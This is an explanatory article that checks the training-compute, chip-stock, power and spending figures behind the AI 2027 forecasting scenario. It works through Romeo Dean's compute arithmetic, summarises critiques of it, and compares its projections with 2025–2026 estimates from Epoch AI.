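# Training compute and automated researcher numbers in the AI 2027 scenario

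## What the scenario says, and the units it uses

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about how artificial intelligence might develop from 2025 to the end of the decade. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work. His four co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, who was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard; and Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger who rewrote the others' drafts to make them readable. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Their stated goal is predictive accuracy.

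AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a company invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the biggest datacenters in the world, and it trains Agent-1, a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 the company's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help. Agent-2 comes next, followed in March 2027 by Agent-3, a "superhuman coder", which means it can do the best human coder's work in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. With Agent-3, algorithms improve four times as fast as they would with humans alone. The multiple reaches ten in June and about fifty in September, when Agent-4 takes over. The story then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down.

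This plot relies on figures for how much computation goes into training each model, and for how many copies of it OpenBrain can then run and at what speed. Both sets of figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of five research supplements to the story. Dean begins with the world's production of AI chips, estimates the share that a leading company could get, and divides that share among its uses. He bases the leading company on OpenAI.

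In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that much of the compute work came early and that the team "basically just ported" it into the scenario. The forecasts of when each AI milestone would arrive came later and mostly explained a timetable the team already had. Lifland added that the team could have adjusted the compute numbers a bit without changing the story much. Readers can therefore check the compute figures without first accepting or rejecting the plot.

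### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers, the form in which computers usually store decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. AI 2027 puts the training compute of GPT-4, the OpenAI model it uses as a baseline, at 2×10^25 FLOP. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works.

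Regulators also measure training compute in FLOP. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and the American AI Diffusion Framework set a threshold at 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The first model that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, could place above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. OpenBrain's first model uses 10^27 FLOP, ten times the American threshold, which real developers had only just crossed when AI 2027 appeared.

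Dean measures hardware in H100-equivalents, or H100e. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most widely in 2024, and it performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Nvidia's later B200 performs about 2.5×10^15, so one B200 counts as 2.5 H100e. Dean estimated that the world had roughly 10 million H100e in early 2025.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. It is below 100% because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, or about 3.5×10^19 in a day. Dean assumes 40% when he projects the leading company's growth, but 30% when he sets out its compute budget year by year. Using 40% instead of 30% raises a compute total by a third.

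Precision causes a similar problem. A computer can store a number in 16 bits or, more coarsely, in 8. A modern AI chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the same hardware running for the same time yields two different totals. Dean counts training compute in 16-bit operations and treats 2×10^28 of them as equal to 4×10^28 at 8 bits. A comparison between a real model and the scenario's can be off by a factor of two if their figures count different kinds of operation.

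Training has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict roughly an internet's worth of text. For example, it learns to continue "Pleased to meet" with "you". Post-training then builds skills and behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding the model when its code passes a test. Dean's training totals cover both stages. He estimates that pre-training took 60% of OpenAI's training compute in 2024, and expects it to take only 10% of the leading company's in early 2027.

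The remaining terms concern running a trained model. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. AI 2027 sets human thinking speed at 10 words per second, or about 13 tokens, so a copy running at 30 times human speed produces around 400 tokens per second. A copy is one stream of work, and many copies can share a single loaded set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. If one machine loads the weights once and works on 440 tasks at the same time, Dean counts 440 copies. A workforce of 200,000 copies therefore needs far fewer than 200,000 machines.

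### The figures in order

The table lists the scenario's main figures. The dates for OpenBrain's models are the training periods in Dean's supplement, and the last column shows each training total as a multiple of GPT-4's.

| Date | Model or hardware | Figure | Multiple of GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 | 2×10^25 FLOP | 1 |
| Oct 2024 – May 2025 | Agent-0 | 10^27 FLOP | 50 |
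| Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | Agent-1 | 4×10^27 FLOP | 200 |
| Late 2025 | New datacenters, once running | Able to train a 10^28 FLOP model | 500 |
| Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | Agent-2 | 2×10^28 FLOP | 1,000 |
| Mar – Aug 2027 | Agent-3 | A further 10^28 FLOP | 1,500, with Agent-2's included |
| Aug – Dec 2027 | Agent-4 | A further 10^28 FLOP | 2,000, with Agent-2's and Agent-3's included |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 at work | 200,000 copies at 30 times human thinking speed | – |
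| June 2027 | Agent-3 at work | 250,000 copies at "superhuman speed" | – |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 at work | 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed | – |

Agent-3 and Agent-4 are listed as additions because Dean expects no large pre-training run in 2027. OpenBrain keeps post-training the large model it trained in 2026, and each new name refers to a further period of post-training.

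The dates overlap for the same reason. Agent-3 is already writing code in March 2027, the month its training period begins. AI 2027 warns that "finishes training" is by then a misnomer, because OpenBrain keeps updating its models while they are in use, and updates Agent-2 every day. In March, Agent-3, the superhuman coder, has therefore been trained with little more than Agent-2's 2×10^28 FLOP, and it reaches 3×10^28 only by August.

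AI 2027 treats the 200,000 copies running in March 2027 as a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times. Running them takes about 6% of OpenBrain's compute.

### Two misreadings

In its passage on the new datacenters, AI 2027 says that once they are running they will "be able to" train a 10^28 FLOP model. Such a run would take 150 days, according to a note in the PDF edition (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The hardware, described in another note, is 2.5 million H100s on several linked campuses, drawing 2 gigawatts. Agent-1 itself took 4×10^27 FLOP, according to both the chart beside the passage and Dean's table. That is 40% of what the new datacenters could do in those 150 days. Many readers take 10^28 FLOP to be the size of Agent-1, an easy mistake because Agent-1 is introduced one paragraph after that figure.

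The other mistake is in AI 2027 itself, which calls 10^28 FLOP "a thousand times more than GPT-4", although 10^28 divided by GPT-4's 2×10^25 is 500. The figure may be rounded to the nearest power of ten. The ratio is exactly 1,000 for Agent-2. Dean uses a ratio of about 1,000 to estimate the size of the model that OpenBrain will have in early 2027, and he shows the division in a footnote, 2×10^28 over 2×10^25. AI 2027's *Research* page gives the same ratio, summarizing the compute forecast as AIs trained with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute.

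A factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties in a forecast like this one, but it matters for testing the scenario by date. Agent-2's training runs until March 2027, so someone who takes the late-2025 passage literally will look for a model trained with a thousand times GPT-4's compute more than a year too early. The claim to test at the end of 2025 is that a company has hardware that could reach 500 times GPT-4's compute within five months.

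### How firmly the authors hold the numbers

The year in the title was the authors' modal year, the single most likely one, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as human experts at nearly all intellectual work. They explained this in a note of November 2025, adding that their medians were "somewhat longer". For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, give every other year less, and spread much of the remaining probability over the 2030s. The mode would be 2027, but the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, could be 2031. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and that his own was around 2031.

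When the AI Futures Project later published new forecasts, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and so overstated how much the group's timelines had lengthened. The group corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

The forecast also becomes less certain over time. AI 2027 calls its predictions through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the later ones because they mostly extend existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, which the authors consider much harder to predict. They think the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower than written. On this reading, the figures for Agent-0, Agent-1 and the datacenters are better grounded than the counts of copies, which all fall in the less certain period.

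Dean also grades his own sections, marking those on chip production and on the distribution of chips among companies "uncertain but informed". He calls the section on how a leading company divides its compute among uses "a best guess not an informed forecast". He labels the section on running the AI researchers "uncertain but informed" too, which seems generous, because its budget is the 6% share from the best-guess section and its hardware is a chip that Dean expected a leading company to design for itself by 2027. He is more cautious in his summary, where he groups this section with those that depend heavily on the scenario's rapid progress coming true. The training totals also rely on the best-guess section, but with less risk, because they use a training share of about 40%, which Dean estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and barely changes until 2027.

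Since publication, the authors have moved their dates both later and earlier. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later, to about 2030. That February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder is a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder.

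The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was accelerating progress by a factor of 1.7, which the scenario reaches five months later. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and the scenario has that milestone in August 2027. METR's estimate measures pace, though, and a company could reach the scenario's pace with far fewer copies than OpenBrain runs, or with smaller training runs.

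## How the training figures were derived

Dean gets each training total with a single multiplication, in which the training share is the part of the company's chips that it uses for training:

training FLOP = world stock × company's share × training share × 10^15 FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds of training

Errors in these inputs also multiply. If the stock, the two shares, the utilisation and the training time were each 20% lower than forecast, the total would be about a third of the forecast.

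### The world's stock of chips

The forecast counts only chips at least a quarter as efficient as an H100, a threshold Dean sets just below the efficiency of Nvidia's best chip of 2021. He expects this stock to grow by a factor of 2.25 each year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

At that rate, each year's new chips add more computing power than all older chips combined. The world makes 11 million H100e in 2025, 25 million in 2026 and 60 million in 2027, so factories have to produce 60% of the final stock in 2027. A delay of a few months in that year's production would lower the figures for Agent-3 and Agent-4 but not for Agent-1.

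The growth rate of 2.25 is the product of two others, 1.35 for better chips and 1.65 for more of them.

The factor of 1.35 a year is Epoch AI's historical trend for chip efficiency, which Dean checks against Nvidia's plans. He expects Rubin, the generation after the B200, to perform 6×10^15 FLOP per second, six times as much as an H100. But a Rubin chip also has about 2.4 times the H100's area, so its performance per unit of area is only 2.5 times as high, or about 1.35 times a year over three years. He measures performance by area because he also measures production by area, and would otherwise count the increase in chip size twice.

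To get the 1.65, Dean looks for the inputs to AI chip production that will run short first. These are advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory with very dense connections, and high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Silicon wafers will not run short, because AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, in 2023, and would need only about 40% by 2027 even if production doubled every year. Suppliers expanded packaging and high-bandwidth memory capacity by a factor of about 2.5 in 2024 but were planning for only about 1.6 a year after that. Dean expects them to beat their plans and double capacity each year. He then divides by 1.2, because newer designs are harder to make, and gets roughly 1.65.

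This estimate is fairly cautious, since it is close to the suppliers' own plans. It applies only through 2027, after which Dean expects wafers to become the limit and annual growth in chip production to slow from 1.65x to about 1.25x.

### The leading company's share

Dean separates the companies that own chips from those that use them. OpenAI owned very few in 2024 and rented most of its hardware from Microsoft, so he had to infer its usage from its bills. In comments on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as romeo, he calculates that about $6 billion a year, at $2.50 an hour for each H100, pays for an average of roughly 274,000 of them. The forecast itself uses 250,000 as the average for 2024 and 460,000 for the end of the year, which was about 5% of the world's stock.

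He expects the leading company's share to reach 15–20% by the end of 2027. Part of the increase comes from Microsoft, whose share of the world's chips he projects will rise from 13% to 18%. Part also comes from datacenters that the leading company builds for itself from late 2026, spending about $90 billion to acquire 6% of the world's AI compute. Smaller users' shares shrink; for example, the share used by the rest of the United States, outside the big AI developers, falls from 23% to 11%.

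The stock of compute grows 2.25 times a year and the leading company's share of it grows 1.5 times, so the company's compute grows about 3.4 times a year. It increases fortyfold from early 2025 to the end of 2027, from about 500,000 H100e to as many as 20 million.

The leading company's share of compute is a weaker premise than the total stock. The stock depends on packaging and memory plants, which take years to build and whose owners announce their plans, while the share depends on contracts the company has not yet signed. Dean calls the assumption that one company pulls ahead at all "a relatively high point of uncertainty" and says readers can take his leading company to mean any of the top one to three.

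### The share spent on training

Dean estimates that OpenAI spent 40% of its compute on training in 2024, or about 100,000 H100s on average. He checks this against the runs he thinks the company did: one pre-training run of about 3×10^26 FLOP, using 100,000 H100s for four months, and reinforcement learning on a similar number for two and a half months.

Those runs add up to six and a half months, but the average of 100,000 H100s covers twelve. The remaining compute could have gone to smaller models, failed runs or repeated post-training. Dean's table assigns the whole training budget for a period to a single model, so if a real company divides its training compute this way, his totals are closer to an upper limit on one model's training compute than to an estimate of it.

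The share of OpenBrain's compute used for training falls from 30% in early 2027 to 20% at the end of the year. OpenBrain keeps the amount of hardware in training roughly level, partly because copying the model's weights to more sites would make them easier to steal. It gives most of its new chips to experiments, which take 35% of its compute by the end of 2027.

### Working through the table

For each model, Dean lists the world's stock of H100e, OpenBrain's share of it, the portion of that share used for training, and the training period, but not the steps between these and his totals. For Agent-1, the world has 18 million H100e, OpenBrain uses 9% of them, and 40% of those are in training, which makes 648,000 H100e. Over eight months at 30% utilisation, they perform 4.1×10^27 operations, and Dean's table lists 4×10^27.

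The same calculation for all five models gives these results, counting both the first and the last month of each period:

| Model | Months | Stock × company's share × training share | H100e in training | Total at 30% utilisation | Total at 40% | Dean's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | 8 | 10M × 6% × 40% | 240,000 | 1.5×10^27 | 2.0×10^27 | 10^27 |
| Agent-1 | 8 | 18M × 9% × 40% | 648,000 | 4.1×10^27 | 5.5×10^27 | 4×10^27 |
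| Agent-2 | 12 | 38M × 14% × 36% | 1.9 million | 1.8×10^28 | 2.4×10^28 | 2×10^28 |
| Agent-3 | 6 | 60M × 16% × 24% | 2.3 million | 1.1×10^28 | 1.5×10^28 | A further 10^28 |
| Agent-4 | 5 | 80M × 18% × 20% | 2.9 million | 1.1×10^28 | 1.5×10^28 | A further 10^28 |

The training table almost certainly uses 30% utilisation. At that rate, the results for Agents 1 to 4 all match Dean's after rounding, whereas at 40%, the other rate he uses, most are clearly too high.

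For Agent-0, the method gives 1.5×10^27, 50% more than the total in the table. Dean doesn't explain the difference, but his figures for the end of 2024 would nearly remove it. With a stock of 8.5 million H100e and a share of 5%, OpenBrain has 170,000 H100e in training, and eight months at 30% gives 1.1×10^27. Dean may have rounded this down or kept an earlier estimate. The discrepancy matters little to the later figures because they don't build on the Agent-0 total.

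Agent-2 gets about 4.4 times as much training compute as Agent-1, partly because it trains for twelve months instead of eight, which accounts for a factor of 1.5. In eight months, it would reach only 1.2×10^28 FLOP.

The 2027 figures may be too high. Dean estimates that OpenAI's hardware achieved 35% utilisation in pre-training but only 20% in post-training, which takes at least 90% of training compute in 2027. If those percentages refer to time on the hardware, average utilisation would fall to about 21%, and Agent-3 and Agent-4 would each add about 8×10^27 FLOP instead of 10^28. Agent-4's cumulative total would then fall from 4×10^28 to about 3.6×10^28 FLOP, a change well within the forecast's other uncertainties.

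### What a run of 10^28 requires

Training a 10^28 FLOP model in 150 days, or about 13 million seconds, takes 1.9 million H100e at 40% utilisation, or 2.6 million at 30%. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on its late-2025 datacenters, which have 2.5 million H100e. That is enough at 40% utilisation and slightly too few at 30%.

But the run would take all 2.5 million H100e. According to Dean's table, the whole company uses an average of only 1.6 million between July 2025 and February 2026 (9% of 18 million), so 2.5 million must be close to everything OpenBrain has at the end of that period, including the chips that serve its customers. If it used its usual 40% for training, it would need about 6.4 million H100e in total to finish the run in 150 days at 30% utilisation. It doesn't have that many until the second half of Agent-2's training at the earliest.

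This is why OpenBrain doesn't have a model trained with 10^28 FLOP for most of another year. On the hardware in Dean's table, Agent-2's training passes 10^28 FLOP after about six and a half months, in October 2026.

The datacenters also have to work together. In 2024, by Dean's account, OpenAI probably could not have trained on much more than 100,000 H100s at once, because its other chips were in different places with poor connections between them. In *AI 2027*, billions of dollars' worth of fibre-optic cable lets distant campuses work almost as if they were next door. Dean assumes that any chips the company assigns to training can contribute to the same model, so his multiplication has no term for the connections between sites. Reinforcement learning makes this assumption more plausible, because separate sites can generate most of the practice attempts without exchanging much data.

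### Growth in steps

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, checked the forecast against Nvidia's schedule and the sites under construction. The forecast produces a smooth curve because it multiplies a smoothly growing stock by a smoothly growing share, but a company's largest training system grows in jumps, when a new site opens with a new generation of chips.

*Slowdown After 2028* gives the sizes of these jumps. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, or about 7,000 H100e. The leading models of early 2025, Grok-3 and GPT-4.5, used about 100,000 H100s. For the next step, OpenAI planned to use a site in Abilene, Texas, from 2026. It would have 400,000 to 500,000 chips (about 1.1 million H100e) from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. At 40% utilisation, the site could perform about 4.6×10^27 operations in four months, slightly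 more than training Agent-1 requires and less than half of 10^28.

From this Nesov concluded that no model of late 2026 would exceed 10^28 FLOP in 16-bit operations, and that reaching 10^28 would take about twice the power of Abilene. Rubin chips would come next, but he did not expect anyone to start training on them before late 2026, and thought 2027 much more likely. For late 2027 he gave a range of 10^28 to 4×10^28 FLOP. The top of that range equals Agent-4's total, so he did not rule out the scenario's figures. He objected that OpenBrain would have less compute than the plot suggests for some months around the start of 2027, while it waited for the next datacenters.

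Dean, replying as romeo, agreed with most of this. He also expected Rubin to come into use in early 2027, and he placed an early version of Agent-2 at 10^28 in late 2026. This matches the arithmetic above, in which Agent-2 reaches that total in October. He accepted that companies had a reason not to rush, because Nvidia planned to follow Rubin within about a year with a much larger version, Rubin Ultra. He didn't know of that plan when he wrote the forecast. But he argued that demand for chips would be unusually urgent by 2027, because the scenario's AI is speeding up research by then.

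Up to late 2026, Nesov and Dean reach nearly the same number from different evidence, which is a good reason to trust it. Nesov works from individual sites, and Dean from world supply. After that date, Dean's forecast requires OpenBrain to double its total within about five months, and he defends the pace by pointing to events in the story. That defense is consistent, but it makes the later figures depend on the story.

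### Electricity

OpenBrain would need about 10 gigawatts of electricity at the end of 2027, or 0.8% of American generating capacity. Dean's forecast puts the world's stock of chips at 100 million H100e by then, of which OpenBrain uses 15–20%. An H100 needs about 1,000 watts, including cooling and other equipment, but Dean expects the average to fall to 550 watts per H100e by 2027 as newer chips replace it. One early objection was that OpenBrain would need 70 gigawatts, an absurd amount for one company. That figure came from treating the world's entire stock as OpenBrain's and using the power consumption of old chips.

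The objection's world total is harder to dismiss, because Dean's own figure for all AI datacenters at the end of 2027 is 62 gigawatts, not far below the objection's 70. Dean's figures for 2025 and 2026 are 15 and 29 gigawatts, so builders would have to add 33 gigawatts in 2027. The summary of 2026 in AI 2027 gives 38 gigawatts for that year instead of 29, which would make the 2027 increase smaller. If the power were not ready, chips would sit in warehouses, and Dean's calculation would include more chips than anyone could use.

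*Thoughts on the AI buildout* is optimistic about the supply of most datacenter parts, because suppliers expand when buyers pay enough, but less optimistic about the supply of workers. The 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site employed more than 5,000 people. At that ratio, adding 33 gigawatts at once would take nearly 140,000 workers. This is possible, since the United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, though many would have to leave other work.

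### Money

In spring 2025, some readers also doubted that anyone would pay for such large runs. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.5, which they found disappointing for its size, and they asked why investors would fund a model a hundred times larger. GPT-4.5 took about 3×10^26 FLOP, so a hundred times as much is 3×10^28, which is Agent-3's cumulative total.

The comparison overstates the gamble in two ways. First, OpenBrain scales up GPT-4.5's approach by much less than a hundred times. GPT-4.5 relied mainly on pre-training, which Dean expects to take only 40% of training compute in 2026. On that share, Agent-2's pre-training uses about 8×10^27 FLOP, some 27 times as much as GPT-4.5. Second, a datacenter costs much more than a training run, because the owner can reuse the chips afterwards. OpenBrain's 2.5 million H100e cost $100 billion to build. Renting that many for 150 days at the 2024 price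 of $2.50 an hour would cost $22.5 billion.

*Comments on “AI 2027”*, a long critique on LessWrong, argues that investors could not provide the required $100 billion, and more each year. It estimates that the forecast has OpenBrain controlling $400 billion of equipment by 2027. Raising about that much would be the largest financial transaction in history, and investors would get only part of a company that had never made a profit. The critique also rejects the forecast's revenue of $140 billion in 2027, because OpenAI itself expected to reach $125 billion only in 2029.

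Dean replied that *AI 2027* is a modal forecast, not a median one, and that critics should judge it on its own assumptions. If AI agents became as capable and reliable as the story says, he thought $140 billion might be too low. He added that OpenBrain stands for whichever company is ahead, so OpenAI's forecast for itself is not the right comparison. The critic argued that even with those capabilities, a better product would not bring in money as quickly as Dean supposed, because large companies often take longer to agree to a big software purchase than OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over its rivals.

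Nesov took a position between them. He thought revenue and investment would follow if reliable agents arrived, but that spending would otherwise stall for several years at around $100 billion per training system. He also thought that nobody, even inside the leading companies, yet had the evidence to tell which would happen.

The order of events supports the critic more than Dean admits. OpenBrain has to pay for its 2027 hardware largely in 2026, before the superhuman coder exists. *AI 2027* gives it $35 billion of revenue and $40 billion of computing costs that year, so it can't pay for the expansion from its own revenue. Its investors have to commit the money based on Agent-1, which the scenario compares to a "scatterbrained employee".

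## How the compute figures compare with 2025 and 2026

By December 2026, twenty months after AI 2027 appeared, two of the three years in Dean's forecast are nearly over. People who ask whether compute is "on track" often confuse three quantities: the world's stock of chips, the chips one company uses, and the operations used to train a single model. The world's stock and the leading company's use are close to Dean's figures, but the largest known training run is far smaller than the scenario's.

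### The world's chips

Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, but buyers need time to install the chips. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Dean's 2025 figure was therefore about right if he meant chips sold, and somewhat high if he meant chips running.

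Dean's forecast of the compute stock contained two errors that partly cancelled. He started too high, at 8.5 to 10 million, whereas Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025 implies a starting point of about 7 million. He also expected slower growth, a factor of 2.25 a year.

Dean compares chips by their 16-bit speed, whereas Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses their 8-bit speed. The difference rarely changes the result, because a chip that is twice as fast as an H100 at one precision is usually about twice as fast at the other.

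The rate of new sales is the best guide for 2026. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November. Buyers added roughly 13 million H100e in 2025, so at that rate they would add about 33 million in 2026. Total sales would then reach about 53 million by the end of the year, with a little over 40 million running. These extrapolated figures are at or above Dean's 40 million. Hardly any of the growth came from Rubin, the generation that Dean expected in early 2027. Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

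### One company's chips

Dean expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100e in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. He had OpenAI in mind, which is also the easiest company to check because it has disclosed the electrical capacity of the datacenters it rents. That capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses these figures and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling to estimate that OpenAI used 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. This implies an average of between 0.9 and 1.1 million for 2025, depending on how steadily the hardware arrived.

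That was 10–15% of the compute running worldwide. Dean's table gives 9% of a somewhat larger total, which is nearly the same number of chips. Epoch's estimate leaves out the hardware Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and including it might add about 25%.

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold again during the year, reaching 7 million H100e in December. The average for the year would then be about 3.8 million, or about 3.2 million if computing power tripled instead. Dean's 4 million is at the top of this range or just above it. His forecast that OpenBrain would draw about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027 also looks less strange than it did in 2025, since OpenAI's own internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

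AI 2027 has OpenBrain spending $40 billion on compute in 2026, and OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Critics in 2025 doubted that investors would pay for expansion on this scale. They were wrong about 2026, but the scenario's spending is much larger in 2027.

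The scenario is less accurate about how far one company leads. Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100e in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

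Google DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the top American companies were zero to two months apart, compared with three to nine months in AI 2027.

### The compute in one model

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. That is half the total the scenario gives Agent-0, its first and smallest model, and an eighth of the total for Agent-1, which OpenBrain finishes training in February 2026. Epoch's November dashboard lists no larger run.

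xAI's record among known training runs may reflect its unusual openness about hardware as much as the size of its runs. It disclosed the types and numbers of chips at its main sites, whereas outsiders have to work out these details for most developers from satellite photographs and building permits. xAI is now part of SpaceX and appears in the table as SpaceXAI. It had the fewest chips of the five developers, and OpenAI had nearly three times as many.

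Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued from Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 5×10^27 FLOP, slightly more than Agent-1's training run. But Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025, so the trend doesn't establish whether anyone has trained a model that large.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's model from a year earlier, but they described their uncertainty as extremely wide. Some outsiders suspected that this had already begun to change. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* identifies Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, as probably the first models since the original GPT-4 to be notably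 larger and also use every current technique. A model with more parameters usually takes more compute to train, but outsiders can't calculate the total without knowing how much data each company used.

Forecasters have also had to allow for this secrecy. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* asks whether anyone will train a model using at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The organisers will settle the question using developers' statements if there are any, and otherwise Epoch's estimates. If Epoch has stopped publishing estimates, they will consult experts.

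The scenario was wrong if it meant that outsiders would see a 10^27 FLOP training run in 2025. It is still unknown whether a company did one privately that year or has done one since.

### Why the largest run did not keep up

If OpenAI did not train a model with 10^27 FLOP, lack of chips is a poor explanation. An eight-month run of that size takes about 160,000 H100e at 30% utilisation, roughly a sixth of the average number OpenAI had in 2025. OpenAI would instead have preferred to use the hardware for something else.

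Part of the reason is that GPT-4.5, despite its size, seems to have disappointed OpenAI. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI seems to have turned to post-training a smaller model, which would let it run more practice attempts for the same money and serve users at a lower cost. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably continuations of the same pre-trained model, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Epoch's analysts estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

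Dean had foreseen the shift to post-training, but he also expected each model's total training compute to keep rising, as if any compute cut from pre-training would immediately go to post-training.

In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and half for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute went into final runs, compared with the 40% that Dean assigns to training. Using a quarter instead of 40% would lower Agent-1's total from 4×10^27 FLOP to about 2.5×10^27. That is still five times Grok 4's total, so the split between experiments and training explains only some of the gap. Companies also release new models more often than they used to, and they may be spreading their training budget over several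 models, while Dean assigns it all to one.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in 2026, so a company that uses chips for a giant training run gives up more revenue than it would have a year earlier.

Serving users also limits the size of the model itself. Nesov argues in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that a flagship model with trillions of parameters needs machines in which closely connected chips share several terabytes of memory. He says that Nvidia's systems were about a year behind this requirement, and that OpenAI, which relied on them, therefore couldn't serve a model as large as its rivals' even if it could train one. If he is right, OpenAI had little reason to train a model that large.

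### Could anyone train a 10^28 FLOP model in 150 days?

AI 2027 made this claim about the datacenters that OpenBrain was building in late 2025, and hardware is easier to check than a secret training run. The run needs 1.9 million H100e at 40% utilisation or 2.6 million at 30%.

OpenBrain's sites draw 2 gigawatts, and OpenAI had nearly as much at the end of 2025, with 1.9 gigawatts. But OpenAI's power supported only 1.74 million H100 equivalents, compared with OpenBrain's 2.5 million. If all of OpenAI's hardware had been devoted to a single training run for 150 days at 40% utilisation, it could have performed about 9×10^27 operations, but that hardware was spread over many places.

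No single datacenter is large enough yet. The table lists the largest at the end of 2025, the largest now, and the sites that Epoch AI, as of June 2026, expected to overtake it. The last two columns show how much computation each could do in 150 days.

| Site | Date | H100e | FLOP at 30% | FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Dec 2025 | 470,000 | 1.8×10^27 | 2.4×10^27 |
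| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Nov 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.8×10^27 | 7.8×10^27 |
| Goodnight (Google) | Oct 2027, projected | 2.0 million | 7.8×10^27 | 1.04×10^28 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Nov 2027, projected | 3.5 million | 1.4×10^28 | 1.8×10^28 |
| Meta Hyperion | Jan 2028, projected | 3.7 million | 1.4×10^28 | 1.9×10^28 |

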